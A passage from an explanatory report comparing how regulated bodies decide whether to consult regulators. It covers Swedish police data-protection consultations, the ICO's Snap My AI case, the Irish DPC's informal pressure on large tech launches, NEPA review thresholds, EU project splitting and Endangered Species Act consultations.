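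Sweden's regulator, Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten (IMY), explains how to apply both triggers in *Vägledning om förhandssamråd enligt brottsdatalagen* (2025), its guidance on the Swedish law that implements the directive. In one invented example, an authority wants to give all its field staff body-worn cameras. The authority first asks whether this new type of processing could intrude on people's privacy in a particularly serious way. It could, so the authority carries out a DPIA and plans its safeguards.

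Under the GDPR, the authority would not have to consult if it decided that its safeguards had made the risk acceptable. Under the Swedish law, it must also ask whether body-worn cameras are a type of processing that involves a particular risk. Many police forces already use such cameras, but IMY treats a technology as new if it is new to the authority, or even to one branch of it. The cameras also bring new routines for storing and analysing film, and they may record people in vulnerable situations. IMY therefore thinks these facts favour consultation, even though the authority has adopted effective safeguards and the cameras will probably cause no particular risk in practice.

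Another of its cases is an AI service that receives crime reports from the public and sorts them into categories. Employees check how it has recorded and sorted each one. In the hospital example, a human check like this could lower the risk score enough to avoid consultation. IMY still favours consultation here, because the authority deploying the service has not used AI to handle cases before and the reports may contain sensitive data.

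However, not every project that needs a DPIA meets this trigger. IMY gives the example of an intelligence unit that starts processing more personal data, with the same technology, methods and categories of data as before. If the unit's safeguards are sufficient, it does not have to consult.

An authority still decides for itself whether its project involves a kind of processing that requires consultation, and the answer is not always clear. The directive lets regulators publish a list of these kinds, but IMY has not done so and asks authorities that are unsure to contact it. IMY also wants authorities to consult it if they cannot tell whether their safeguards have reduced the risk enough, although no court has ruled on whether they must.

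The authority must also consult at the right time. IMY needs a concrete technical proposal to assess, but if the authority waits until it has settled the design, advice may come too late to change it. A pilot can require consultation too. When one authority planned to store and process number-plate data only to test the technology, IMY decided that the police rules applied because the test was so closely connected to police work. An authority that consults before a pilot need not consult again before full use unless the plan changes significantly.

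IMY then has six weeks to advise, plus a month if there are special reasons. This period starts only when the file is complete, and files often omit something, such as an assessment of proportionality or an important risk. The advice is not binding, and IMY very rarely tells an authority to drop its plan.

### What police consultations add to the Swedish count

In IMY's experience, Swedish authorities submit most of their consultation requests because of the type of processing. These cases include the use of DNA-based genealogy databases, a new biometric register, automatic analysis of camera footage, and cameras on and in vehicles. When the government prepared the law, it expected most consultations to arise from residual risk instead.

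About six of Sweden's 13 consultations in 2025 came from law enforcement. Seven law enforcement authorities, including the police, customs and the prison service, commented on the draft guidance. If these are the main authorities the law covers, they averaged just under one consultation each that year. The other seven or so consultations came from companies, municipalities and hospitals, which are far too numerous to have consulted at that rate.

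If the type of processing triggered most of the six requests in 2025, as Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten (IMY) says is usual, the residual-risk trigger accounted for two at most. This is the most direct evidence that the additional trigger, the type of processing, matters, because the same authorities are subject to both triggers and deal with the same regulator. But the numbers are tiny, and IMY gives this breakdown only for 2025.

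The comparison with other organisations is weaker. Police forces use sensitive data about people without their consent, and a large force starts more risky projects than a typical company. Swedish law also requires the police to consult before significant changes to existing processing, which the directive does not. They know their regulator well, and IMY held a workshop with the police and customs on consultation in June 2024.

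Fear of punishment is unlikely to explain why authorities consult. Under the police law, IMY opened seven supervision cases from 2023 to 2025 and issued no orders, bans or fines. IMY can order an authority to consult if it discovers a missed consultation, but with so few cases it may not discover many.

Even with the broader trigger, IMY thinks it probably receives few requests for how fast police technology is developing. Several authorities had asked for more guidance on when to consult, so uncertainty about the test may explain some of the missing requests.

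Sweden's figures also include a duty with a much clearer trigger. Under a temporary EU regulation, online services that choose to scan for images of child sexual abuse must first consult the data protection regulator. Sweden's regulator, Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten, received no such consultations from 2023 to 2025. This may mean that no service it supervises scans for such images, which would be fairly easy to check.

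## AI and social media products launched without prior consultation

Counts of consultations can't show what happens inside a firm that doesn't consult, but Britain's regulator, the ICO, was able to see this in one case. In 2023 it investigated Snap, the American company behind the messaging app Snapchat, over a chatbot called My AI, and obtained every version of the company's DPIA. The ICO sets out the history in its *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024). In Ireland, the regulator twice learned of a large company's plans shortly before a launch, and each time the company postponed it.

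These cases are known only because they became public, so they can show how a firm comes to launch a product without consulting a regulator, but not how often this happens.

### Snap's five assessments

My AI is a chatbot in Snapchat that uses a language model from OpenAI. Snap began considering such a feature in January 2023. It launched My AI to Snapchat+ subscribers on 27 February and to everyone else in Britain, where Snapchat had 21 million monthly users, on 19 April, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023). Before the wider launch, about 35 per cent of My AI's daily users in Britain were aged 13 to 17.

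Snap therefore went from first idea to first launch in at most about eight weeks. A formal consultation could have more than doubled that time. Snap dated its first DPIA three days before the launch, so it could not have consulted the ICO about that assessment without postponing the launch.

| DPIA | Date | What else was happening | Recorded residual risk to users aged 13 to 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
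| First | 24 February 2023 | Three days before the launch to subscribers | High |
| Second | 13 April 2023 | Six days before the launch to all British users | High |
| Third | 19 May 2023 | The ICO formally demanded the DPIAs that day | High |
| Fourth | 26 May 2023 | Snap sent this version to the ICO that day | High |
| Fifth | 22 November 2023 | Nearly seven weeks after the ICO's preliminary notice | None rated high |

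In the first four versions of its risk assessment, Snap wrote that the risks it had found for all users would be "compounded" for teenagers. It rated harm to teenagers as "probable" and "significant", and the overall risk as "high". In the section on reducing risks, it marked the residual risk to teenagers as "high" and the risk itself as "accepted". Snap had therefore recorded the finding that triggers the duty to consult under Article 36, but it did not consult the regulator.

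Snap did approach the ICO informally on 17 March, after the first launch, when it asked for a meeting and put My AI on the draft agenda. They met on 20 April, the day after Snap opened the chatbot to everyone. The ICO then asked Snap to answer eight questions it had published about generative AI, and later asked for the DPIA. Snap replied that the DPIA was a "live document" and that it "was not minded to share it at this stage".

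On 19 May the ICO issued an information notice, a formal demand for documents. Snap sent the latest version of its DPIA a week later, redacted copies of the earlier versions on 31 May, and full copies of all four on 5 June. If Snap had consulted the ICO on the date of its first DPIA, a fourteen-week consultation would have ended on 2 June, three days before the ICO received all four versions in full.

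### Why the case ended without a sanction

On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued Snap a preliminary enforcement notice, which sets out provisional findings and invites a reply. The ICO alleged that Snap had launched My AI without an adequate DPIA, in breach of Article 35, and without consulting the ICO, in breach of Article 36. It proposed to order Snap to stop using British users' data for My AI until Snap had produced a new DPIA and the ICO had confirmed in writing that it complied. For My AI, the order would have required something close to authorisation by the ICO, instead of leaving Snap to classify the risk itself.

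Snap replied that "high" was a mistake. In a signed witness statement, a senior executive said that staff had met between 22 and 24 February and concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk to teenagers to medium. According to Snap, the first DPIA recorded this wrongly, and nobody noticed when the error was carried into the next three. The ICO found some inconsistency in Snap's account and noted that the error had gone uncorrected through four rounds of a process Snap called "careful, thorough and rigorous". But it accepted the explanation and concluded that Snap had not been obliged to consult.

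Snap's explanation is plausible in some respects. A firm that understood the trigger and wanted to avoid it is unlikely to have written "high" four times, and Snap had put My AI on the agenda for a meeting itself. However, the ICO provisionally found that the first two DPIAs listed no additional safeguards for children, so it is hard to see from them how a "compounded" risk had come down to medium. Snap said that its detailed assessments were in separate internal documents. Even on Snap's account, a team worked through four versions of the form without noticing that they showed a high residual risk to children.

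Article 36 requires consultation where a DPIA "indicates" a high risk, and all four of these DPIAs did. The ICO went beyond what the documents said and considered what Snap had actually concluded. Under that approach, a regulator must establish what a firm's staff believed before the launch to prove a breach, and the best witnesses to that are the staff. This was one regulator's decision, not a court ruling, so another case might be decided differently.

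The result also depended on treating residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, as the trigger for consultation. In its fifth DPIA, Snap still rated some risks to teenagers as high before safeguards, including the risk that they would not understand how My AI used their data. If this inherent risk were the trigger, as the article's wording suggests, Snap would have had to consult however good it thought its safeguards were.

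Snap's fifth DPIA was far more thorough than the earlier versions, giving reasons where they had given one-word ratings. Snap assessed seven general risks, such as harmful answers and users sharing sensitive data, before and after safeguards, and explained which alternative safeguards it had considered and rejected. It assessed the risks to teenagers separately, under each of the 15 principles of the ICO's code for children's online services. After accounting for safeguards, Snap lowered its rating of the risk that teenagers would misunderstand how their data was used from high to low, and its rating of the risk of unsuitable content, including adverts, from high to medium.

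Some of this described safeguards Snap already had. By July 2023 it was sending OpenAI's system information on whether a user was a teenager, so that My AI could adjust its answers. Snap made other changes during the investigation. In December it revised the notice people see when they first use the chatbot. It had earlier removed that notice's warning against sharing confidential information. By February 2024 parents could switch off My AI on a teenager's account.

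When the ICO closed the case in May 2024, it no longer had grounds for the order it had proposed, because Snap had produced a new DPIA. It assessed Snap's compliance as of 22 November 2023 and made no final finding on whether the DPIAs Snap had at launch were good enough. Nor did it endorse Snap's judgements about risk, including Snap's rating of the residual risk. For example, Snap had concluded that people would, if anything, be more careful about what they told My AI than about what they typed into older online services. The ICO treated this as evidence that Snap had considered the question, and did not decide whether the conclusion was reasonable.

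The ICO (2024) called the investigation a "warning shot for industry" and said it had led Snap to carry out a more thorough review. But the case may not deter other firms, because Snap launched on time, kept its product running and corrected its paperwork nine months later.

### Facebook Dating and Bard

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead GDPR regulator for many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. On Monday 3 February 2020, Facebook told the DPC that it planned to launch a dating service in the EU ten days later. The DPC (2020) said that it had not heard of the service before, and that Facebook had sent neither its data protection impact assessment nor any record of how it had made its decisions. The following Monday, DPC officers inspected Facebook's Dublin office and collected documents. Facebook told the DPC the next night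 that it had postponed the launch.

Facebook replied that it had no legal obligation to notify the DPC of product launches and had done so as a courtesy, two weeks in advance. In the same statement to the news site TechCrunch, which the Allard School of Law quotes, a spokesperson said the company had finished the DPIA well before the planned launch and had shared it when the DPC asked.

Facebook was right about the law, since the GDPR contains no general duty to announce a product or submit a DPIA. In its statement, the DPC complained about late notice and missing documents, neither of which is an offence in itself. It did not accuse Facebook of breaching Article 36.

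Facebook launched its dating service in 32 European countries on 21 October 2020, just over eight months late. CNN (2020) reported that Facebook had changed the sign-up process to show that the service belonged to Facebook and came under its data policy. Users could more easily choose whether their profiles showed details such as religious beliefs. Facebook also clarified that it would show a person's city but not their exact location, and would not use sensitive data from the dating service in its main product.

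Google gave more notice of its chatbot, Bard. The DPC later said Google had told it in May 2023 of a launch planned for June, according to The Irish Times' *Google launches Bard chatbot in Europe* (2023). But in the week of the planned launch, the DPC still had no detailed briefing and had seen no DPIA or supporting documents, Silicon Republic reported. The DPC told the press that it had urgently asked for them and that Bard would not launch that week, according to RTÉ. Google said it had been talking to privacy regulators to address their questions.

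Bard reached the EU on 13 July, about a month late. Google had added clearer notices about how it used and stored data, and let users refuse to have their conversations reviewed. It also agreed to review the product and report to the DPC after three months.

On 15 June the British regulator, the ICO (2023), also asked Google for any DPIAs covering Bard or PaLM 2, the language model behind it, and warned that it might issue an information notice if Google did not comply. Two national regulators were requesting Bard's risk assessment in the same week, and Google seems not to have volunteered it to either.

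In 2024, after the talks about Bard, the DPC opened an inquiry into whether Google had carried out any legally required DPIA before training PaLM 2, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. When a regulator first hears about a chatbot weeks before its launch, the developer has already trained the model.

### Informal pressure instead of formal consultation

Facebook and Google had not yet launched their products when the DPC raised its concerns, and both delayed their launches. Snap had already launched My AI when it met the ICO, and kept it available for the thirteen months until the case closed. The timing probably mattered. Before a launch, a company that wants it to go smoothly has good reason to satisfy the regulator. Once the product is out, the regulator usually has to prove a breach before it can force the company to withdraw it.

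In the two Irish cases, the DPC obtained the documents, a pause and changes to the product, which is much of what Article 36 is meant to provide, without having to show that either company had found a high residual risk. But the companies lost some certainty, because informal talks have no deadline. Facebook's delay was about two and a half times the normal maximum for a formal consultation.

Bad publicity and formal powers both give the regulator more leverage. The DPC itself announced Facebook's postponement two days after its inspection. Later that month, the DPC (2020) reported that Facebook had withheld an election-day reminder during the Irish general election because it could not resolve the DPC's transparency concerns in time. RTÉ reported that three large technology firms postponed or revised projects that year after the DPC intervened.

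In 2024, after talks with the DPC, Facebook's parent company, Meta, paused a plan to train a language model on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. That same year, X (formerly Twitter) agreed to suspend its use of personal data to train its chatbot, Grok, only after the DPC went to the High Court. The DPC describes both cases in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) and stresses that talking to it before a launch does not give a company "advance approval".

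The DPC now treats these talks as a regular part of its work. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (DPC, 2026) describes them as a voluntary "quasi-regulatory sandbox", separate from the DPC's formal inquiries, through which the regulator can influence a product before any processing begins. According to Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, the DPC discussed about 180 AI products and services with companies between 2021 and 2025. The DPC's annual report for 2025 records 352 supervisory contacts with multinational technology companies that year.

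These figures are far higher than the Finnish and Swedish counts of formal consultations for 2024, but they count informal contacts, which may be no more than a question or a follow-up. Many of the products may also have carried little risk. The DPC began 200 of the 352 contacts, so even the companies it knows best often wait to be asked. Informal pressure also works only if the regulator hears of the plan and has staff to pursue it, which is more likely when Google launches a product than when a hospital buys software to read chest scans.

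Two cases from late 2026 suggest that this is still how regulators deal with the largest AI products. On 4 December the DPC published a statement on AI model training, AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf, for instance by reading and answering email) and other personalized intelligence tools. Several companies had planned to train their models on private messages that such tools could reach, including messages from people who had never agreed to it or even heard of the tool. The DPC told the companies that this would break the GDPR, and they promised not to do it. The DPC did not name the companies, say who made first contact or mention any formal consultation.

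This time, the ICO was in contact with Meta before the company launched its agent Muse in Britain, according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (24 November 2026). It had told Meta that users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. The ICO did not mention Article 36 in the statement, or whether it had seen a DPIA. Meta has agreed to a monitoring and reporting scheme so that the ICO can scrutinise Muse as it develops, but the scheme is voluntary, so Meta could presumably leave it.

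## Environmental impact assessment: staying below the threshold

Under the GDPR, an organisation decides in private whether its project is risky enough to bring to the regulator. Under environmental law, a public body usually decides whether a road, pipeline or housing estate needs a full environmental impact assessment (EIA), a study of its likely effects made before approval. That body often has to publish its reasons, so more of these decisions are on record, including some in which developers or agencies changed or divided a project to avoid a full EIA.

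### Three levels of review in the United States

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), enacted in 1970, requires American federal agencies to study the environmental effects of what they plan to build, fund or permit. It applies to a private company's project when the company needs something from a federal agency, such as a permit to lay a pipeline across federal land. The company may write the study or pay for it, but the agency remains responsible for its content.

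The lightest level of review is the categorical exclusion. An agency lists types of activity that normally have no significant effect, and can approve a project of a listed type without further study unless it finds extraordinary circumstances. The Bureau of Land Management, for example, has exclusions for snow fences and for nesting platforms for wild birds.

If no exclusion applies, the agency can write an environmental assessment, a study of whether the project's effects could be significant. If they could be, the agency must prepare a longer environmental impact statement, which describes the affected environment, compares alternatives and identifies unavoidable harm. Otherwise the agency issues a "finding of no significant impact", and NEPA requires nothing more.

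The level of review also determines whether an outside regulator examines the project. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews and publicly comments on every draft impact statement. It must refer any project it finds environmentally unsatisfactory to the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees NEPA. An agency that stops at the shorter assessment normally avoids this review.

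Staying below the threshold also saves money and time. From 2003 to 2012, the Energy Department paid contractors a median of $1.4 million for an impact statement and $65,000 for an assessment, according to the Government Accountability Office's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014). Across all agencies, impact statements completed in 2012 took an average of 4.6 years. The Energy Department's assessments took 13 months on average, and its exclusions took a day or two.

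### How many projects get a full study

The best official estimate comes from CEQ, which told the GAO that about 95 per cent of reviews are exclusions, less than 5 per cent are assessments and less than 1 per cent are full impact statements. The shares vary between agencies.

| Reviews covered | Number | Exclusions | Assessments | Impact statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies, CEQ estimate | not counted | about 95% | under 5% | under 1% |
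| Energy Department, 2008–2012 | 9,060 | 95% | 2.6% | 2.4%, including supplementary analyses |
| Forest Service, 2008–2012 | 14,574 | 78% | 20% | 2% |

These figures are rough because most agencies track only their impact statements. Officials at the Energy Department and the Forest Service said their totals leave out some routine exclusions, so the true share of exclusions is probably higher than the table shows. Even the impact statements are hard to count. Three compilations of EPA data for 2008 to 2012 gave totals of 2,317, 2,321 and 2,363. They count documents, so a project with a draft and a final statement appears twice.

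A newer dataset gives similar results for energy projects. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) analysed a collection of NEPA documents that a government laboratory assembled, most of them from 2000 to 2025. Of about 32,000 energy-related reviews, 91 per cent were exclusions. The share was 96 per cent at the Energy Department and 87 per cent at the Bureau of Land Management, the two agencies with the most complete records. The collection has few documents from several other important agencies, including the Army Corps of Engineers and the regulator of interstate gas pipelines.

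Congress intended much of this. Many exclusions cover administrative tasks or research grants, and Zapatka and Landau found that larger solar projects were more likely to get the more intensive reviews. But they warn that counting exclusions doesn't show whether each project qualified for one. About 95 per cent of American solar capacity is on private land and needs no federal decision that would trigger NEPA, but we can't tell from that figure how many developers chose private land to avoid a review.

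### Adding safeguards until the study is unnecessary

In 1973 federal agencies prepared about 2,000 impact statements, counting drafts and revisions, but by 1995 the number had fallen to 608. CEQ estimated from a 1993 survey that agencies were writing about 50,000 of the shorter assessments a year. Rawlins (2007), in *Institutionalizing the Mitigated FONSI*, cites these figures and argues that agencies have come to use long assessments in place of full statements. Some of the fall may be because the early count included many projects that were already under way when NEPA took effect and needed a first review.

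The usual method is the "mitigated finding of no significant impact". For example, a company might apply for a federal permit to open a quarry that would draw water away from a wetland. The agency finds that the damage could be significant, which would require a full statement. The company then offers to pump less in summer and to return the water to the wetland. The agency reassesses the damage with these safeguards in place, concludes that it is no longer significant and issues the finding. As with residual risk under the GDPR, the agency counts the safeguards before they have been shown to work.

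If only one or two effects of a project would require a full statement, the project team can reduce them enough to avoid the statement. Gerrard, in *The Effect of NEPA Outside the Courtroom*, calls this the "tourniquet effect" and says that the great bulk of projects pass through NEPA this way. That can be true only of projects that need at least an assessment, since about 95 per cent of reviews are exclusions, which need none.

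CEQ originally rejected the practice. In 1981 it told agencies that a project that would have significant effects needed a full statement even if safeguards were possible. Thirty years later it reversed its position in its *Final Guidance for Federal Departments and Agencies*, which lets an agency skip the full statement if it or the applicant commits to the safeguards and sets up a way to make sure they happen.

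### Why avoiding the study can help the environment

In *Toward a smarter NEPA*, the legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen (2002) argues that the shortcut can do some good. He describes the impact statement as a "penalty default", a requirement so unattractive that people will change their behaviour to escape it. An agency can escape it by reducing the harm, so the cost of the study gives the agency a reason to protect the environment.

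This incentive could be strong. At the Energy Department, the median cost of an impact statement was $1,335,000 higher than that of an assessment. If safeguards costing $500,000 made the damage insignificant, the agency would save $835,000 and avoid years of delay by adopting them, so it would have a reason to do so even if it didn't care about the wetland.

The argument is stronger because NEPA requires agencies to study harm but not to prevent it. A full impact statement must disclose the damage and examine safeguards, but the agency may still choose a damaging plan and need not carry out the safeguards. A quarry that avoids the statement by promising to protect the wetland could therefore do less damage than one that goes through the full review. *Let's Bring a Bit of Substance to NEPA* contrasts NEPA with California's law, which requires public agencies to reduce significant effects whenever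 feasible.

But once the agency can call the remaining damage insignificant, reducing it further saves no more paperwork. The public also loses the comparison of alternatives, which Rawlins considers the most important part of NEPA. In a full statement on the quarry, the agency would have to consider whether another site would be better. If it writes only an assessment, it has little reason to look seriously at other sites once it has decided that the damage at the chosen one is insignificant.

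A more serious problem is that the agency avoids the full statement as soon as it predicts that the safeguards will work. Karkkainen points out that NEPA requires no monitoring afterwards, so nobody can be sure that the damage stays below the threshold. He proposes keeping the incentive but making agencies measure the results and change safeguards that fail.

### The Longhorn pipeline

Rawlins uses the Longhorn pipeline in Texas to show how uncertain such predictions can be. Its owners wanted to convert a crude oil pipeline that was more than 50 years old and had a history of leaks to carry petrol, diesel and jet fuel. The fuel would flow in the opposite direction at higher pressure for another 50 years. The assessment led to a finding of no significant impact, provided the owners adopted 40 safeguards, including leak detection, regular patrols and money to breed an endangered salamander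 in captivity.

The summary of the assessment put the leak rate with these safeguards at 0.00007 per mile per year. Over the pipeline's length of about 700 miles, that comes to 0.049 leaks a year, or about two and a half in 50 years. Whether that is significant depends on where the leaks happen and how large they are, but the per-mile rate looks so small that a reader of the summary could easily have missed that the agencies expected any leaks.

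The estimate also rested on very little evidence. The analysts scored the pipeline's condition and used a curve to convert the score into a leak rate. Only one of the curve's three points came from a real pipeline. The other two were the analysts' guesses about the best and worst possible pipelines. The predicted leaks fell as the analysts repeatedly changed the model. Elsewhere in the assessment, the agencies admitted that the risks remaining after the safeguards "cannot be precisely quantified".

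The two agencies in charge, the EPA and the Office of Pipeline Safety, disagreed about whether to prepare a full statement. They asked CEQ, whose chair recommended the finding of no significant impact. Opponents sued. The trial judge had no doubt that the White House's policy goals had affected the outcome, but the appeals court found no evidence that they had caused it. The appeals court upheld the finding because the agencies had held public hearings and produced 2,400 pages of analysis, and it thought a full statement would waste time.

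Longhorn was unusually controversial, so we can't infer from it how often agencies rely on such weak predictions. It also received much more study than most projects with a mitigated finding. In 2023 Congress limited the main text of an assessment to 75 pages, and Zapatka and Landau found that 83 per cent of later energy assessments were within the limit. Agencies would now have to put most of an analysis like Longhorn's into appendices, which do not count towards the limit.

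There is less evidence on what happens after approval. *New CEQ Guidance on NEPA & Mitigation* (2011), a commentary on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, states that agencies do not always carry out the promised safeguards, and that they may not monitor the results or may keep them from the public. It gives no figures. The lack of required monitoring helps to explain why figures are hard to find. CEQ's 2011 guidance asked agencies to set measurable standards for their safeguards and to report on them, but an agency that ignored this advice could still let a safeguard lapse without anyone outside noticing.

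### Splitting a project in Europe

The EU's directive on environmental impact assessment contains two lists of projects. Projects on the first list, such as motorways and large power stations, always need a full assessment. National authorities decide whether projects on the second list need one, using size thresholds, case-by-case screening or both. Britain kept this system after leaving the EU. In England, a council must screen a housing scheme if it has more than 150 homes or covers more than 5 hectares, which means deciding whether its likely effects are significant enough to require a full assessment.

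A developer can try to avoid screening by dividing a project. Suppose a company plans 280 homes on 9 hectares, which exceeds both limits. If it instead submits two applications, each for 140 homes on 4.5 hectares, both fall below the limits. Suppose also that each home generates five car journeys a day and the nearest junction can take only 1,000 more a day. Each half adds 700 journeys, so the junction can handle either half but not the 1,400 from both. The council could approve both applications without an environmental assessment of the combined traffic.

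The same threshold could also lead a developer to do less harm. A company that cut its plan from 280 homes to 150 would avoid screening too, and its estate would add only 750 journeys a day. Neither the smaller estate nor the divided one would appear in a count of applications above the limit, so the count couldn't be used to tell them apart.

*Criteria for Identifying Splitting of Projects (Salami-Slicing) Tactic* (Pouikli and Tsakalogianni, 2022) defines splitting as dividing a larger project into smaller units before or during the assessment procedure. The EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly ruled against the practice. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), it held that splitting projects must not defeat the purpose of the Environmental Impact Assessment Directive, and that a country may not set thresholds that exempt all projects of a certain type when their combined effects are likely to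 be significant. In *Commission v Spain* (2004), which concerned one section of a railway between Valencia and Tarragona, it applied its reasoning on splitting to long lines built in short stretches.

Courts still have to decide when two developments count as one project. In an English case, the building company Larkfleet challenged the planning permission for a relief road connected with a new housing development. Hawkins, summarizing the ruling, explains that a combined effect on the environment does not by itself make two developments a single project, but the authority must consider the cumulative effects when it assesses each one. The court dismissed the challenge because the road had received a full assessment that took the housing into account.

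That approach protects the environment only if at least one of the projects gets an assessment. Neither half of the 280-home estate reaches the threshold, so their combined traffic might never be studied unless the council treats them as one project. A shared owner, access road and drainage plan would be good evidence for doing so. But developers also build in phases for ordinary reasons, such as using sales from the first phase to pay for the second. The standard of proof therefore matters, and Hernández Riera examines it for Chile, where developers can also evade assessment by dividing a project.

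It is unclear how often splitting happens. Enríquez de Salamanca (2016), in *Project splitting in environmental impact assessment*, concludes that it is much more common than people generally accept. He bases this on literature, legislation, court cases and practice, mainly in Spain, rather than on a count of split projects. He also finds that developers and authorities split projects for various reasons besides avoiding assessment. He recommends, among other remedies, more use of strategic environmental assessment, which studies a whole plan before anyone proposes the individual projects.

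Application records would allow a more direct test. If councils received many applications for 140 to 150 homes and very few for 151 to 160, developers would probably be adjusting their plans to stay within the limit. Researchers would then have to check neighbouring sites and their owners to find out which developers had split an estate and which had built a smaller one.

### Who decides, and who can object

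Splitting a housing estate into separate applications is much easier to detect than lowering a risk score in a data protection impact assessment. A planning application for 140 homes is public, so people living nearby can see that the same company has applied to build on the next field, whereas a hospital keeps its risk scores in its own files. A neighbour who thinks the council has made a mistake can also ask a court to review its decision.

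The United States differs less from the GDPR, because a federal agency planning its own project also decides how much study the project needs, which is close to self-classification. Exclusions can also be hard for outsiders to see, because agencies do not document all of them when they use them. Zapatka and Landau recommend that every agency publish its exclusion decisions.

No regulator can punish an agency for breaking NEPA, so enforcement depends largely on lawsuits. According to the GAO, opponents filed 94 cases in 2011, compared with an average of 129 a year from 2001 to 2008, and the government wins most of them. Even a small chance of a lawsuit can affect how agencies behave, but Karkkainen thinks they often protect themselves by producing huge, uninformative documents.

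Since 2025, the courts, the White House and Congress have all given agencies more freedom in these decisions. On 29 May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 in favour of a federal board that had approved an 88-mile railway in the Uinta Basin. Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) summarises the decision as requiring courts to give agencies substantial deference. The board also did not have to study the effects of upstream and downstream projects that were separate from the railway in time and place. In the Larkfleet case, by contrast, the English court expected each assessment to cover the cumulative effects of related projects. The American ruling also makes a successful challenge less valuable. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* explains that a court that finds a review inadequate can leave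 the approval in place while the agency corrects it.

CEQ withdrew the regulations that had governed NEPA reviews across the government, provisionally in February 2025 and then finally in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), which took effect on 8 January. The law firm Pillsbury notes that CEQ concluded it had no authority to bind other agencies, whose own procedures are now the main rules. In September 2025, CEQ had told agencies to revise those procedures to speed up permits, according to Orrick's *CEQ Issues Final Rule Eliminating NEPA Regulations Path to NEPA Reform* (2026). The three levels of review remain, but agencies can now differ more in how they choose among them.

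Congress then changed the act itself. The House approved the Senate's version of the new law by 249 votes to 176 (EconoTimes, *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote*, 2026), and President Trump signed it two days later, on 3 December 2026 (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). The law narrows the range of federal decisions that NEPA covers and creates new exclusions, including certain gas pipeline activities, geothermal tests and infrastructure repairs costing less than $10 million (Johansson, *BAAJA and NEPA*, 2026). Like England's limit on homes, the cost limit could encourage splitting, since an owner might present an $18 million repair as two $9 million repairs.

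The law also cuts the time for bringing certain challenges from six years to 150 days. Johansson notes that the effect depends heavily on when the 150 days begin. If they begin with the agency's decision, people living near an excluded project could lose their chance to sue before construction starts and they learn that the agency never studied the project.

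## Threatened species: an American and an Australian consultation duty

American federal agencies have considerable freedom to decide how much study a project needs under NEPA. They have less freedom when a project might affect a threatened species, because the Endangered Species Act of 1973 requires them to consult a government wildlife service. One of the two services recorded about 12,000 consultations a year between 2008 and 2015. Australia's main environmental law has a similar aim, but it leaves farmers who want to clear woodland to decide whether they need to notify the federal government, and they usually haven't done so.

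### How an American agency consults

Section 7 of the Act requires every federal agency to ensure that the projects it funds, permits or carries out are not likely to "jeopardize" a species on the endangered list, meaning to appreciably reduce its chances of survival and recovery. Agencies must also avoid destroying or damaging habitat that the government has designated as critical. The Fish and Wildlife Service advises them on land and freshwater species, and the National Marine Fisheries Service on most marine species and on fish such as salmon that migrate between rivers and the sea.

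Suppose a company wants to build a dock in Florida, in water where sea turtles feed. It needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, so the Corps must decide whether the dock "may affect" the turtles. If the Corps decides that the dock will have no effect, it can issue the permit without contacting the National Marine Fisheries Service. Otherwise it must consult the service.

Most consultations begin and end informally. The Corps might tell the service that the dock is not likely to harm turtles, because the builders will stop their machines whenever one comes near. If the service agrees in writing, the Corps has met its duty. The regulations give the service 60 days to reply, and the two sides can extend that deadline. This stage is optional, as the energy information site OpenEI notes, so an agency that expects harm can go straight to formal consultation.

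In a formal consultation, the service has 135 days to study the project in detail and write a "biological opinion", unless the parties agree on an extension. It usually lets the project go ahead with measures to reduce the number of animals the project will kill or injure. If the service concludes that the project would jeopardise a species, it must suggest an alternative that is technically and economically feasible. If no such alternative exists, only a cabinet-level committee can exempt the project. The committee is nicknamed the "God Squad" because it can allow a species to die out.

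### What the American records show

*Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision* (Malcom and Li, 2015) is the largest study, covering all 88,290 consultations that the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded from January 2008 to April 2015. It found that no project was stopped or extensively altered because the service had found jeopardy or damage to critical habitat. Li, who worked for the conservation group Defenders of Wildlife, told Congress in *Testimony of Ya-Wei Li* (2017) that informal consultations made up 92.3 per cent of the total and took a median of 13 days. Formal ones took a median of 62 days, and a fifth ran past the 135-day limit.

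Those times start when the agency has given the service enough information, so they exclude the time spent preparing the file. The marine service is also much slower. *Same law, diverging practice* (Evansen, Li and Malcom, 2020) found that it finished only 30 per cent of its formal consultations within 135 days. One consultation on a Hawaiian longline fishery was still unfinished after 720 days in September 2020, according to the Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council's *Recent Formal ESA Consultations for WPRFMC Fisheries* (2020).

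The next table compares Malcom and Li's results with those of an older study that Li described to Congress and a later study of the marine service, *Novel data show expert wildlife agencies are important to endangered species protection* (Evans, Malcom and Li, 2019). The number of formal consultations in the second row comes from High Country News.

| Service and period | All consultations | Formal | Jeopardy | Projects stopped |
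|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and Wildlife Service, 1987–1991 | 73,560 | about 2,000 | 350 findings | 18 |
| Fish and Wildlife Service, 2008–April 2015 | 88,290 | 6,829 | 2 consultations | 0 |
| National Marine Fisheries Service, 2000–June 2017 | 24,893 | 4,934 | 72 consultations | 0 |

One of the two jeopardy cases in Malcom and Li's data concerned the Forest Service's plan to use fire retardants in national forests, and the agency then revised the plan. The other concerned water management in California's Central Valley, which threatened a small fish called the delta smelt. The water project could continue if its operators adopted the Fish and Wildlife Service's alternatives, but farmers blamed these for a shortage of irrigation water.

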